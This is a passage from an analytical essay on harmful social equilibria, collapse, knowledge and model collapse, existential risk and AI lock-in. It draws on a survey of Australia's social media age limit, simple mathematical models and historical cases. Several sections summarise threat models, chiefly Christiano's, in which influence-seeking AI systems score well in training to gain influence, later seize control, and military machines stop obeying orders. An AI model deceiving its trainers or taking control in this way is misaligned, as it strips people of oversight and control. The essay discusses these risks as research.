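| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth of the children who would have had accounts no longer did, so the law had a modest effect. Most children with accounts kept them or opened new ones. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Much of the law's shortfall therefore came from platforms not checking ages, and eSafety is still investigating whether those platforms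 broke the law.

The changes in attitudes are more encouraging. If people stay on a platform mainly because they would be left out without it, a law can help by leading more people to stay off. Although most children still use social media, fewer now think that those without it are missing out, and fewer parents feel pressure to give in. These shifts could make it easier for the next group of 10-year-olds to stay off. They could also fade if platforms continue to do few checks, since a small deterrent may not be enough to break up a network that is already large.

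So far, the children don't seem much better or worse off. About 65% said the restrictions had no impact on them, and most reported little or no change in well-being. Some moved to other services, with the share using Pinterest rising from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. More parents also did not know their child was using social media, which could be harmful because children who use it secretly may be less likely to ask for help.

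Three months is too short to judge the policy, and the survey has no comparison group of similar children not subject to the law. The children also got a few months older between surveys, and children tend to use more social media as they grow up, so the fall in accounts may slightly understate the law's effect. Further surveys will follow the families for two years.

### What the corrections left unchanged

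Australia's law changes who may have an account, and New Mexico's order would change how long children can use one. Neither changes what the ranking algorithm is designed to maximise. Companies have made changes of that kind themselves. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, and X reduced the influence of angry replies. Companies can reverse these changes at any time.

Courts and legislatures have good reasons to start with rules on ages, hours and warnings. A judge can state such a rule in a sentence and check whether a company follows it. An order to rank posts by how much they benefit users would need a measure of benefit, and platforms would then optimise for that measure. Christiano's argument about repairs already applies here in a mild form, because the easiest rules to enforce are not necessarily the ones that would help most.

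A ban on a particular practice avoids part of this difficulty. A legislature could prohibit autoplay for children on every platform without measuring anyone's well-being. It could also require companies to give independent researchers enough access to test different rankings, and then revise the rules as results came in. The verdicts and the Australian law are some evidence that society can respond, but they don't yet show that it can change the main objective of a feed.

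The public can act before it agrees on the harm. Australia passed its law even though researchers still disagree about how much social media affects teenagers. About two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions both before and after they began. Clarke expects uncertainty about whether anything is wrong to delay repairs, but it did not prevent this law.

Public opinion about AI may be harder to turn into a rule. Jedlička describes both experts and the wider public as divided, with surveys showing conflicting views on jobs, trust and how to govern the technology. Such opinions affect policy only once people organise around a demand, and he does not consider current protests large enough to stop AI from spreading. "No accounts before 16" is a simple demand that one country can adopt. People who want AI to advance more slowly would first have to agree on what to slow down, such as training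 larger models or using them in certain jobs, and then persuade governments that fear falling behind other countries.

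## How a harmful equilibrium differs from collapse

If nobody corrects a harm, a society may keep getting worse, settle into a bad state or break down. Writers on AI sometimes use "collapse" for all three, although each needs a different remedy.

### Definitions of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), defined collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity, which includes specialised jobs, layers of government and long-distance trade. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, which builds on Tainter's theory, lists classic cases such as the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century and the Maya in the ninth.

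Luke Kemp distinguishes several kinds of collapse in *A people's history of collapse*, the introduction to *Goliath's Curse*. A state collapses when its government falls apart, an economy when it breaks down, and a population when many people die. Kemp uses the term "societal collapse" only when all these structures crumble together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The Great Depression, Kemp's example of an economic collapse, was not a societal one because most governments kept collecting taxes and running schools.

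Both definitions concern how organised a society is, and neither requires its people to end up worse off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes researchers who say that many premodern states were unequal and predatory, so most people sometimes prospered after the state fell. By one calculation, wealth inequality in the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. *The people's history of collapse*, a commentary on Kemp's book, notes that most surviving accounts come from emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose.

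A collapse can therefore end a harmful equilibrium, but it would be a terrible way to end one today, since few people could feed themselves if shops and power stations stopped working.

| | Slow decline | Harmful equilibrium | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or generations | Little change once a society is in it | Fast compared with the time it took to build the society |
| Institutions | Work, but serve people less well each year | Work, and often help to keep the bad state going | Several stop working at once |
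| Official measures | May rise or fall | Often steady or rising, because people pursue them | Fall sharply, or nobody collects them any more |
| Who notices | People who remember, or who compare records over time | People who can compare it with a better arrangement | Nearly everybody |
| What recovery needs | Removing the cause may be enough | A joint move, large enough that people don't drift back | Rebuilding institutions, perhaps for fewer people |

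A harmful equilibrium can end in collapse. Soviet planning kept much the same faults for about sixty years and then collapsed. A lack of change is not a sign of harm, however. *Simulating Society Transitions* notes that some societies lasted a long time with only tiny changes in structure and population, and some of them may have been good places to live.

### A system with two resting states

One equation is enough to show how a slow decline, a sudden fall and a lasting bad state can all have the same cause. Let x be how well a system serves people, and p the outside support it gets, such as public money or scrutiny by journalists. A negative p means that outside conditions work against the system. The equation is

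dx/dt = x − x³ + p,

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The x term makes success and failure feed on themselves, as when a good school attracts good teachers and a bad one loses them. The −x³ term keeps x from growing or falling without limit.

With p at 0, the system rests where dx/dt is zero, which happens when x is 1, 0 or −1. If x rises from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt is 0.099, so x keeps rising until it reaches 1. If x drops to −0.1, it keeps falling until it reaches −1. The good state at 1 and the bad state at −1 are both stable, and 0 is the tipping point between them.

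The next table shows what happens to the good state as support slowly falls. The last column gives the time the system takes to make up half of a small setback.

| Support p | Good state | Tipping point | Largest fall it can recover from | Time to make up half a small setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
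| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 3.65 |

Until p falls to about −0.385, x declines slowly, and restoring p to 0 would bring it back to 1. At that value, the good state and the tipping point meet and disappear. If p falls any further, x drops to about −1.15. Restoring p to 0 then raises x only to −1, where it stays. This is hysteresis, which also appeared in the experiment with X's feed.

The system can recover only if p rises above 0.385, which is more support than it needed when it was working well. The extra support can be temporary, because once x has climbed past the tipping point, p can return to 0 and x will settle at 1.

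A slow decline need not lead to any of this. If the equation were dx/dt = 1 + p − x, x would follow p down and back up. Someone who saw only the falling x could not tell which equation applied. The speed of recovery from small setbacks is a better clue. With the simpler equation the recovery time never changes, but in the table it is about ten times as long at p = −0.38 as at p = 0. Researchers call this lengthening critical slowing down.

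The equation assumes two stable states, so it is not evidence that any real society has them. It also describes how well a system serves people, but not how organised it is. A drop from 0.58 to −1.15 could happen while every office stayed open and staffed, and neither Tainter nor Kemp would call that a collapse.

### Where the AI accounts end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, with a build-up of smaller harms. Each of these harms leaves society less able to absorb the next, until some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover.

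Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have made it hard to know what to believe, governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. Society survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. People trust neither their governments nor the news, so nobody can organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

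Before the attack, society is in slow decline rather than in equilibrium, because the harms are still growing. In the two-state equation, these harms bring the good state and the tipping point closer together, and the attack then pushes society past the tipping point.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ruining humanity's future, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how a failure could spread and start a collapse, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. They can also help recovery. Vaccines were shipped across borders during the pandemic, and trade recovered.

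Part II of *What failure looks like* gives a more specific reason for permanence. Training keeps the AI systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because developers give successful systems more to do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would by default.

At first, influence-seeking AI systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears. People deal with these cases, but if they handle the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. The collapse begins when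 a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some systems to fail, which disrupts others until they fail too.

Kasirzadeh describes a similar triggering event, but in Christiano's account the systems remain afterwards and people can't get rid of them. If Christiano is right, the gradual change in Part I may never reach a stable equilibrium. It could instead end in a sudden breakdown while profits and reported satisfaction are still rising.

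Christiano also describes a version without any visible catastrophe. One day military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces have not carried it out. They try to respond, but they need the same machines to do so. The lights stay on and offices stay open, so this isn't a collapse, although people have lost control abruptly and perhaps for good. Gradual disempowerment could lead to a similar state without a sudden loss of control.

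### What "knowledge collapse" means

Several recent economic and mathematical models predict a "collapse" of knowledge, and most of them describe a stable bad state.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people often learn two things at once. A doctor who diagnoses a patient learns about that patient and a little about medicine. Knowing about the patient benefits the doctor directly, while the medical knowledge mostly benefits other doctors. If an AI system makes the diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and medicine loses a small contribution. General knowledge also goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. The less of it there is, the less anyone gains from studying a particular case, which reduces effort further.

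The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, effort is proportional to its marginal reward raised to the power ε. If ε is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. If ε is above 4, so that a 10% lower reward cuts effort by more than 34%, there are two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI lowers the high-knowledge state and raises the tipping point between the two states until that state and the tipping point meet, much as falling support does in the two-state equation. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level, though this may take many generations.

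In the bad state, the AI still gives people accurate advice about their own cases. The advice is worthless only because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge.

The paper's remedy also fits the two-state equation. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises it as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy to keep knowledge there. The moratorium works only if enough knowledge remains for people to rebuild it without AI.

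Setting the cap would be difficult. In a very large community, the best accuracy is 1/α of the accuracy that causes collapse (the collapse threshold), where α = 1 + 1/ε. When ε is above 4, α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the threshold. A regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore set the cap too high and cause a collapse.

The assumption about effort is the weakest part. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that collapse is unlikely where professional standards, curiosity or institutions keep people learning. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that requiring a minimum number of years of medical training, for instance, would have this effect. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that in the model, the people in each generation are identical and generations never overlap. Older people who remember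 how to do without AI could teach younger ones, which would probably slow the decline and might prevent it.

In the main version of the model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption fits mathematics badly, because a program can check an AI-written proof and everyone can then use the result. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge by itself, the lowest state no longer has zero general knowledge.

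They argue that people already contribute less, citing falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about topics that ChatGPT handles well. These findings support the first step of the argument, but they don't show that people know less or that ε is near 4.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies a different loop. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety in AI systems that developers train on the output of earlier ones. In the paper's game, people work in pairs, and whatever one partner does benefits both equally. In its illustrative example, human work is worth 2.25 points to each partner and takes 2 points of effort from the worker. AI work takes only 1.5 points of effort. It is also worth 2.25 points at first, but loses 0.1 points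 for every tenth of the population that uses AI.

| People using AI | What one person gains by switching to AI | Average points per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.25 |

People keep switching until half of them use AI. This state is stable because if more than half used AI, human work would bring a better return and some people would switch back. Everyone gets 10% less than before AI existed, and nobody can improve matters alone, so this is a harmful equilibrium in the strict sense. Only the quality of the AI has collapsed, and it is still good enough for half the population to use.

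Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls in this game when the outcome is a stable mix of human and AI work. They conclude that society would be better off without generative AI in such tasks, but the second row of the table shows that a limit could do slightly better than a ban. Their result also requires that AI work is never better than human work, and that developers can't keep poor AI output out of their training data. The first assumption is already false for many tasks. In the same game, AI makes everyone better off when it is used for tasks that people would not bother to do without it.

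*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines both loops in a conceptual model that they have not tested against data. In the model's worst outcome, human thinking and the quality of data decline while the AI settles at a stable level with little diversity.

By contrast, errors in Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, may never settle. People pass on mistakes to each other and take others from AI, which then learns from what people say. Let δ be the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round, μ the share of their information that comes from AI, and α the factor by which sharing multiplies errors. Without regulation, their equations imply that errors die out if

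(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1.

If people catch a fifth of errors, get 30% of their information from AI and multiply errors by 1.2, the result is 0.91 and the errors fade. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 brings the result to 1.08, and the errors keep growing. The equations hold only while errors are small, so they can't show whether the growth would end in a breakdown or level off at a bad state.

### Hidden discontent

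A harmful equilibrium may look more secure than it is because people hide their dislike of it. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Where protest is dangerous, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before they join.

Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Then a bad day at work lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1. That person joins the first protester, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 2 to join. The person with a threshold of 3 joins next, and so on until all ten are protesting.

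The average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a survey might have missed the change even if everyone had answered honestly. Much deeper discontent can also remain invisible. If nine of the ten people had a threshold of 2, the average would be only 1.8, but just one person would protest because nobody would be willing to be the second.

Ten people protesting is an equilibrium even with the original thresholds, since each of them can see nine others. If the person who had the bad day went back to a threshold of 2, the protest would continue. In Kuran's account, a tiny change can end a bad equilibrium, and undoing the change does not restore it. Ending a bad equilibrium need not mean collapse. Poland and Czechoslovakia changed their governments in 1989 while their schools, hospitals and railways kept running.

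Kuran's explanation fits governments that punish dissent better than it fits TikTok, because TikTok's users can complain freely. Learning that many others share their complaints might not be enough to make them leave.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about groups within a state, which can accept their position or rebel at some loss to themselves. In their model, some dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested how much the result depended on their assumptions instead of comparing it with real states.

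### Whether states grow more fragile with age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that states become more vulnerable as they age during their first two centuries. We would expect the opposite if a bad arrangement became harder to dislodge the longer it lasted.

Survival analysis is a method for studying how the risk of death or failure changes with age. If a state's risk of ending were always 0.5% a year, about 61% of states would last a century, and 61% of those would last another. If the risk rose with age, a smaller share of the survivors would last the second century. In a survival analysis of 324 premodern states, the risk rose steeply for about 200 years and then stayed roughly constant at a high level. A second database of 291 political units gave a similar result.

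Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS)*, found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer finding in MOROS rests on far more cases. But *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last, found that for some systems the risk of ending was high at first, then fell, then rose again, so being new isn't always an advantage.

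States may keep ageing even though the risk levels off after 200 years. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the weaker ones end first, so the average risk among the survivors could stay flat even while each of them grows more fragile.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of this fragility, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) points out that their statistics can't distinguish between these causes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they cause collapse depends on a society's internal condition.

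Archaeology offers some more direct evidence of declining resilience. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, when population and maize growing fell and violence rose. According to Resilience, they recovered more slowly each time. The two-state equation predicts this slowing in a system nearing its tipping point, though three recoveries are very little evidence of a trend.

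A harmful equilibrium can also outlast the state it began in, or end before that state does. "Termination" in these data ranges from a new ruling elite to a full collapse. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that provides one of the databases, says some versions count a state as ended once it has lost its independence for 25 years. A conqueror may keep collecting the same taxes from the same peasants, so the harm continues after the state has ended. A government may also abolish a harmful practice and survive for centuries. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that old states are secure, but it doesn't measure how long harmful arrangements last.

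### Efficiency and slack

Pursuing efficiency may make a society more fragile, because spare capacity looks like waste until something goes wrong. Suppose one person answers a helpline and calls average six minutes. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait is six minutes multiplied by ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the person is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait if calls rise by 5% |
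|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | About 40 hours |

A manager who raised ρ from 80% to 95% would report a more productive helpline. Callers would wait longer and, more seriously, a lasting 5% rise in calls would now overwhelm the service. If much of an economy ran this way, its output might look excellent until the next shock. So the pursuit of efficiency that leads to a harmful equilibrium could also make that equilibrium less durable.

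Efficiency also saves money, which can pay for reserves. The helpline could keep extra staff on call, or use an AI system that answers any number of calls at once. Whether people spend the savings on reserves depends on who would suffer in a breakdown. A company has little reason to prepare for a failure if most of the harm would fall on its customers or the state.

Human skill is a reserve too. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) uses "debt" to mean the extra work that people can do only with AI. If an engineer could do 60 units of work unaided and does 100 with AI, the debt is 40. The company's records show 100 units whether the engineer's own ability is 60 or 10, so the company can't tell from them how much work would continue if the AI failed. The engineer can reduce the debt by practising, for example by working through problems by hand, and using AI as a tutor or checker does not add to it.

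Christiano expected that reducing society's dependence on fragile machines would take a large and possibly very expensive effort. Practising for failures takes up a firm's working hours every week and helps only when a rare failure happens, so firms facing strong competition may cut it. Regulators could require it, as they require airline pilots to practise emergencies in simulators.

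## How long it could last and how much would be lost

A society that neither corrects a harm nor collapses could live with it for decades or far longer. People can recover from a bad half-century, but some philosophers who study the long-term future classify a bad state that never ends as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction, even if it kills nobody.

### Catastrophes without deaths

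Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential for good. He sorts the possible outcomes by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible.

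| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never gets there |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity gets there, but in a way that is badly and irreversibly flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity gets there with good prospects, then ruins them for good |

In Bostrom's terms, a harmful equilibrium that stopped technology from advancing would be "permanent stagnation". If the economy kept growing, as the claim allows, "flawed realisation" would fit better. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a future in which machines with no conscious experience replace people, so an enormously productive economy benefits nobody.

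Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe and divides it into three kinds by who wants it. A small group may force it on everyone else, or most people may want it because they don't realise how much better life could be. Or nobody may want it, but the way society works makes it almost impossible for people to change it together. Ord suggests that market forces, population growth or evolution could lead to this third kind, which resembles an office where everyone stays late though nobody wants to, except that it is permanent. The society Christiano describes, which ends up content with a bad path, is closer to the kind most people want.

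Both definitions measure a catastrophe by the future it rules out, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom points out that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of about a century each. Even a small permanent loss would then outweigh almost anything that could happen to the eight billion people alive today.

This reasoning assumes that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and that it is a loss if good lives never begin. *The case for trying to make good futures better* treats losing half of the future's value as equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction, and illustrates such losses by supposing that creating happy people is good. Many people reject that supposition. They think extinction would be terrible for those who died, but no loss to people who were never born.

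They could still object to a lasting bad state, because real people would live worse lives in it than they otherwise could have. This objection can be challenged, since a better arrangement would have led to different couples and different children, so no particular person born later would be worse off because of the bad state. But anyone who wants future people to live well, whoever they turn out to be, has a reason to care how long a bad state lasts.

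### Lost influence and lost well-being

Readers of Christiano's scenario disagree about what people would lose in it. A commenter on Grue_Slinky's critique imagined that everyone alive would lead a great life, better than today's, and that love, honour and justice would survive. In this version, more than 99% of the future's potential value would still be lost, because people could no longer decide what happened to the rest of the universe. The commenter described this view to about six others interested in AI safety, all of whom had instead imagined daily life becoming worse than it is today.

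An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose life on Earth is worth 100 points a year now, and people could eventually add 19,900 points a year by settling other star systems. AI systems raise life on Earth to 110 points but use everything beyond Earth for something worthless. The result is a 10% gain if only life on Earth counts, but a loss of more than 99% if it is compared with the 20,000 points a year people could have achieved.

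Christiano's own view is nearer to the commenter's. In the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he wrote that people could benefit enormously while human reasoning lost out in relative terms. His concern was who would steer the very long-term future. Ngo replied that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle, and asked for reasons to think the harm would outweigh the benefit. Christiano answered that physical power serves any long-term goal about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals, such as those that resemble its training targets, much better than others.

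That answers the comparison with muscle but doesn't show that losing influence is bad in itself. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution either, and competition has always limited how much any generation could decide about the next. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* accepts that people could flourish in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or could one day decide to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy descendants. Its larger concern is a handover that people did not intend and few would endorse.

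Svarc's *Defending Alignment* defines existential risk to include cases where people survive but lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their own destiny. That definition covers the commenter's comfortable world if its people have lost that ability. It may not cover a world in which people keep their freedom but live poor, anxious lives, though most of the evidence from feeds, warehouses and hospitals concerns that kind of harm.

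### Fifty years and a million years

Duration matters even more than severity in these calculations. Suppose a good year is worth 100 points and a year in a harmful equilibrium is worth 90. The next table shows the total loss. In the lower rows, each year counts for slightly less than the one before, either because people care less about the distant future or because something else might end the society first.

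| How much each year counts | Loss over 50 years | Loss over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the year before | 500 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.1% less than the year before | 488 | 10,000 |
| 1% less than the year before | 395 | 1,000 |

The longer loss is 20,000 times as large if every year counts equally, but only about two and a half times as large if each year counts 1% less than the one before, because the years after the first few centuries then add almost nothing. People who agree on every fact about feeds and targets can therefore still disagree greatly about how much is at stake.

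The fifty-year loss is still worth preventing, because it equals the loss of five good years for a whole society. That judgement doesn't depend on any view about the next million years. The loss would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Ord's definition, since people would recover.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to put more priority on preventing lasting bad states, relative to preventing extinction. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems.

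On those assumptions, a permanent 30% loss would be worse for the long-term future than human extinction, which would reduce that future's value by only about 25% on average. This comparison leaves out the deaths in an extinction. Some readers will take the result as a reason to care more about lasting bad states, and others as a reason to distrust guesses about aliens.

### How AI could preserve an arrangement

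Rulers have always died, their successors have wanted different things, and officials have reinterpreted their instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do, could remove these sources of change. They think institutions run by such AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

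MacAskill summarises how a dominant world power could do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It puts that AI in charge of the country, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution.
3. It keeps copies of the AI in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check that newer versions still have the same goals.

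The last step would be like asking Madison and Hamilton in person what they meant by the United States Constitution. MacAskill adds that values could also last because rulers live indefinitely, or because people design their successors to approve of the existing order. If all its citizens were designed this way, a dictatorship would not need to watch them.

He also answers the objection that history never stands still by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Once a civilisation had made nearly every discovery it could, new inventions would no longer threaten the people in power. Forethought estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

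Short-lived power could grow into lasting power, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government has a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years, and uses them to gain a 90% chance of surviving the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods cover more than a million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9¹⁷, or 17%. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving only ten years at a time, its chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero. The argument depends on whether rulers can keep making their power more secure, and surviving the first decade would not show that they can.

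These arguments fit a dictatorship better than a trap nobody wants. They only work if the dominant power can give an AI exactly the goals it intends. In Christiano's slow scenario, people have failed to do this and have trained AI on measurable stand-ins for their goals. If they could reliably give an AI a goal like "keep citizens well informed", they could probably avoid much of the harm. AI systems might still preserve the wrong goals, but nobody would have chosen those goals.

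Some of the same technology would also help people escape a trap. MacAskill describes AI-enforced treaties in which each country could verify that the other's machines would comply. Two countries that both wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken could use such a treaty to slow down together. A single world government could also end competition between countries, but its rulers might deliberately impose a different dystopia in place of the one nobody wanted.

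Other developments could make competition harder to escape. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, rival powers might hold what they had indefinitely, but each might still feel pressure to match the others' output.

### How long past arrangements lasted

Many rulers have tried to make their order permanent, and most failed. Mary I had English Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Hitler promised a thousand-year empire, but it lasted twelve years, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years and seemed permanent, but nearly every country abolished it in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

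An arrangement with a 0.5% chance of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 7,000 times lower. No human institution gives evidence of a risk that low, so the argument that such an arrangement could be permanent depends almost entirely on AI changing the conditions under which institutions survive.

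Some historical changes were never reversed. Forethought cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The Catholic Church lost its dominance over much of Europe within the next two centuries, but the Cathars did not come back. It seems easier to destroy an alternative permanently than to keep a ruler in power indefinitely.

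The lifespans of rulers and states may also be the wrong comparison for an equilibrium that competition produces, because such an equilibrium does not depend on anyone staying in power. When a law firm's partners retire, new associates still compete on hours worked. Thomas Malthus described a much older trap in 1798, arguing that when harvests improved, people had more children until there was no more food per person than before. Historians dispute how closely real societies followed this pattern, but most people stayed poor for thousands of years while hundreds of states rose and fell. Industrialisation and smaller families eventually ended the trap in much of the world.

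This is probably the best historical evidence that a bad equilibrium could outlast every government under it. It also shows that new technology can end such an equilibrium, which could no longer happen if invention eventually runs out, as MacAskill expects.

### Efficiency and the ability to refuse

Ngo argued in March 2026 that economic efficiency often reduces autonomy, by which he roughly means the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. The gains from efficiency are easy to count and arrive soon, while the value of autonomy is hard to price and may become clear only in a crisis. Pursuing efficiency could therefore unintentionally remove people's ability to refuse bad terms.

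Suppose a country saves 2 points a year by buying all its computer chips from one foreign supplier. It would lose 60 points if the supply stopped, and the chance of that is 1% a year. The expected loss is 0.6 points a year, which is less than the saving, but this comparison leaves out the supplier's power to threaten to stop selling. The country would be better off accepting any demand that meant a loss of less than 60 points. Ngo gives the real example of American manufacturing, which moved abroad until even most military supply chains depended on Chinese production.

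Ngo makes a similar point about land value taxes, which economists like because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. A community centre with little income pays little income tax, but under a land tax it would owe as much as a shop on the same site, and might have to close. He thinks groups that can ignore the market are important because they try out other ways of living. If these groups disappear, other people lose examples that could show them what they are missing.

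If medical schools close because AI does the work of doctors, as in Clarke's example, human doctors disappear even though nobody banned them. This kind of loss could help explain how an equilibrium that nobody wants becomes hard to leave.

Ngo does not show that the loss is permanent. A country can rebuild factories and reopen medical schools, at a cost, as long as somebody still knows how. Dependence can also do good. Ngo acknowledges the argument that trade between the United States and China makes war less likely by making it more expensive, though he thinks the United States has become the more dependent of the two. He offers his examples as considerations that economists tend to miss, and has not yet worked out a formal theory of how much efficiency is worth giving up.

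### Whether faster AI overtakes the slow harm

A stable but harmful society would take time to form, and AI may improve too quickly for that to happen. Christiano's *What failure looks like* assumes fairly broad use of AI across society, and says this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were very fast, he expected much the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. In November 2026, he told a Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

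Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10% each year. A reform that takes two years to work then has an 81% chance of working before a takeover, and one that takes twenty years has a 12% chance. If the 10% annual risk lasted only three years, the twenty-year reform would have a 73% chance. A high near-term risk therefore weakens the case for slow projects, and weakens it much more if the risk continues.

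Fast progress could also speed up the slow harm. The handovers that Christiano imagined over decades might take only a few years, while courts, elections and research would still take as long as they do now. For example, the chatbots that Australian families use will probably change several times before the last survey on the age limit.

Ngo asked Christiano why people in the slow scenario could not keep working on the problem and replace their AI systems with better ones later. Christiano answered that they might keep trying and failing, because the problem was very hard or because they never made a serious enough effort. He thought it quite plausible that large investment would come only five to ten years before growth became explosive. After that, everything might look fine to people because they could no longer perceive or affect what was really happening. He also thought it fairly likely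 that, if there was a catastrophe, people would be too disorganised to put up a fight.

80,000 Hours raises the more hopeful possibility that people who avoid the other dangers of AI will have advanced AI to help them with this one. For example, AI could help students negotiate and enforce the joint exit from TikTok that they never managed to arrange. But somebody would have to direct it to do this, and a company that earns money from the trap has no reason to. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is and which measures would help most, so it mainly recommends more research.

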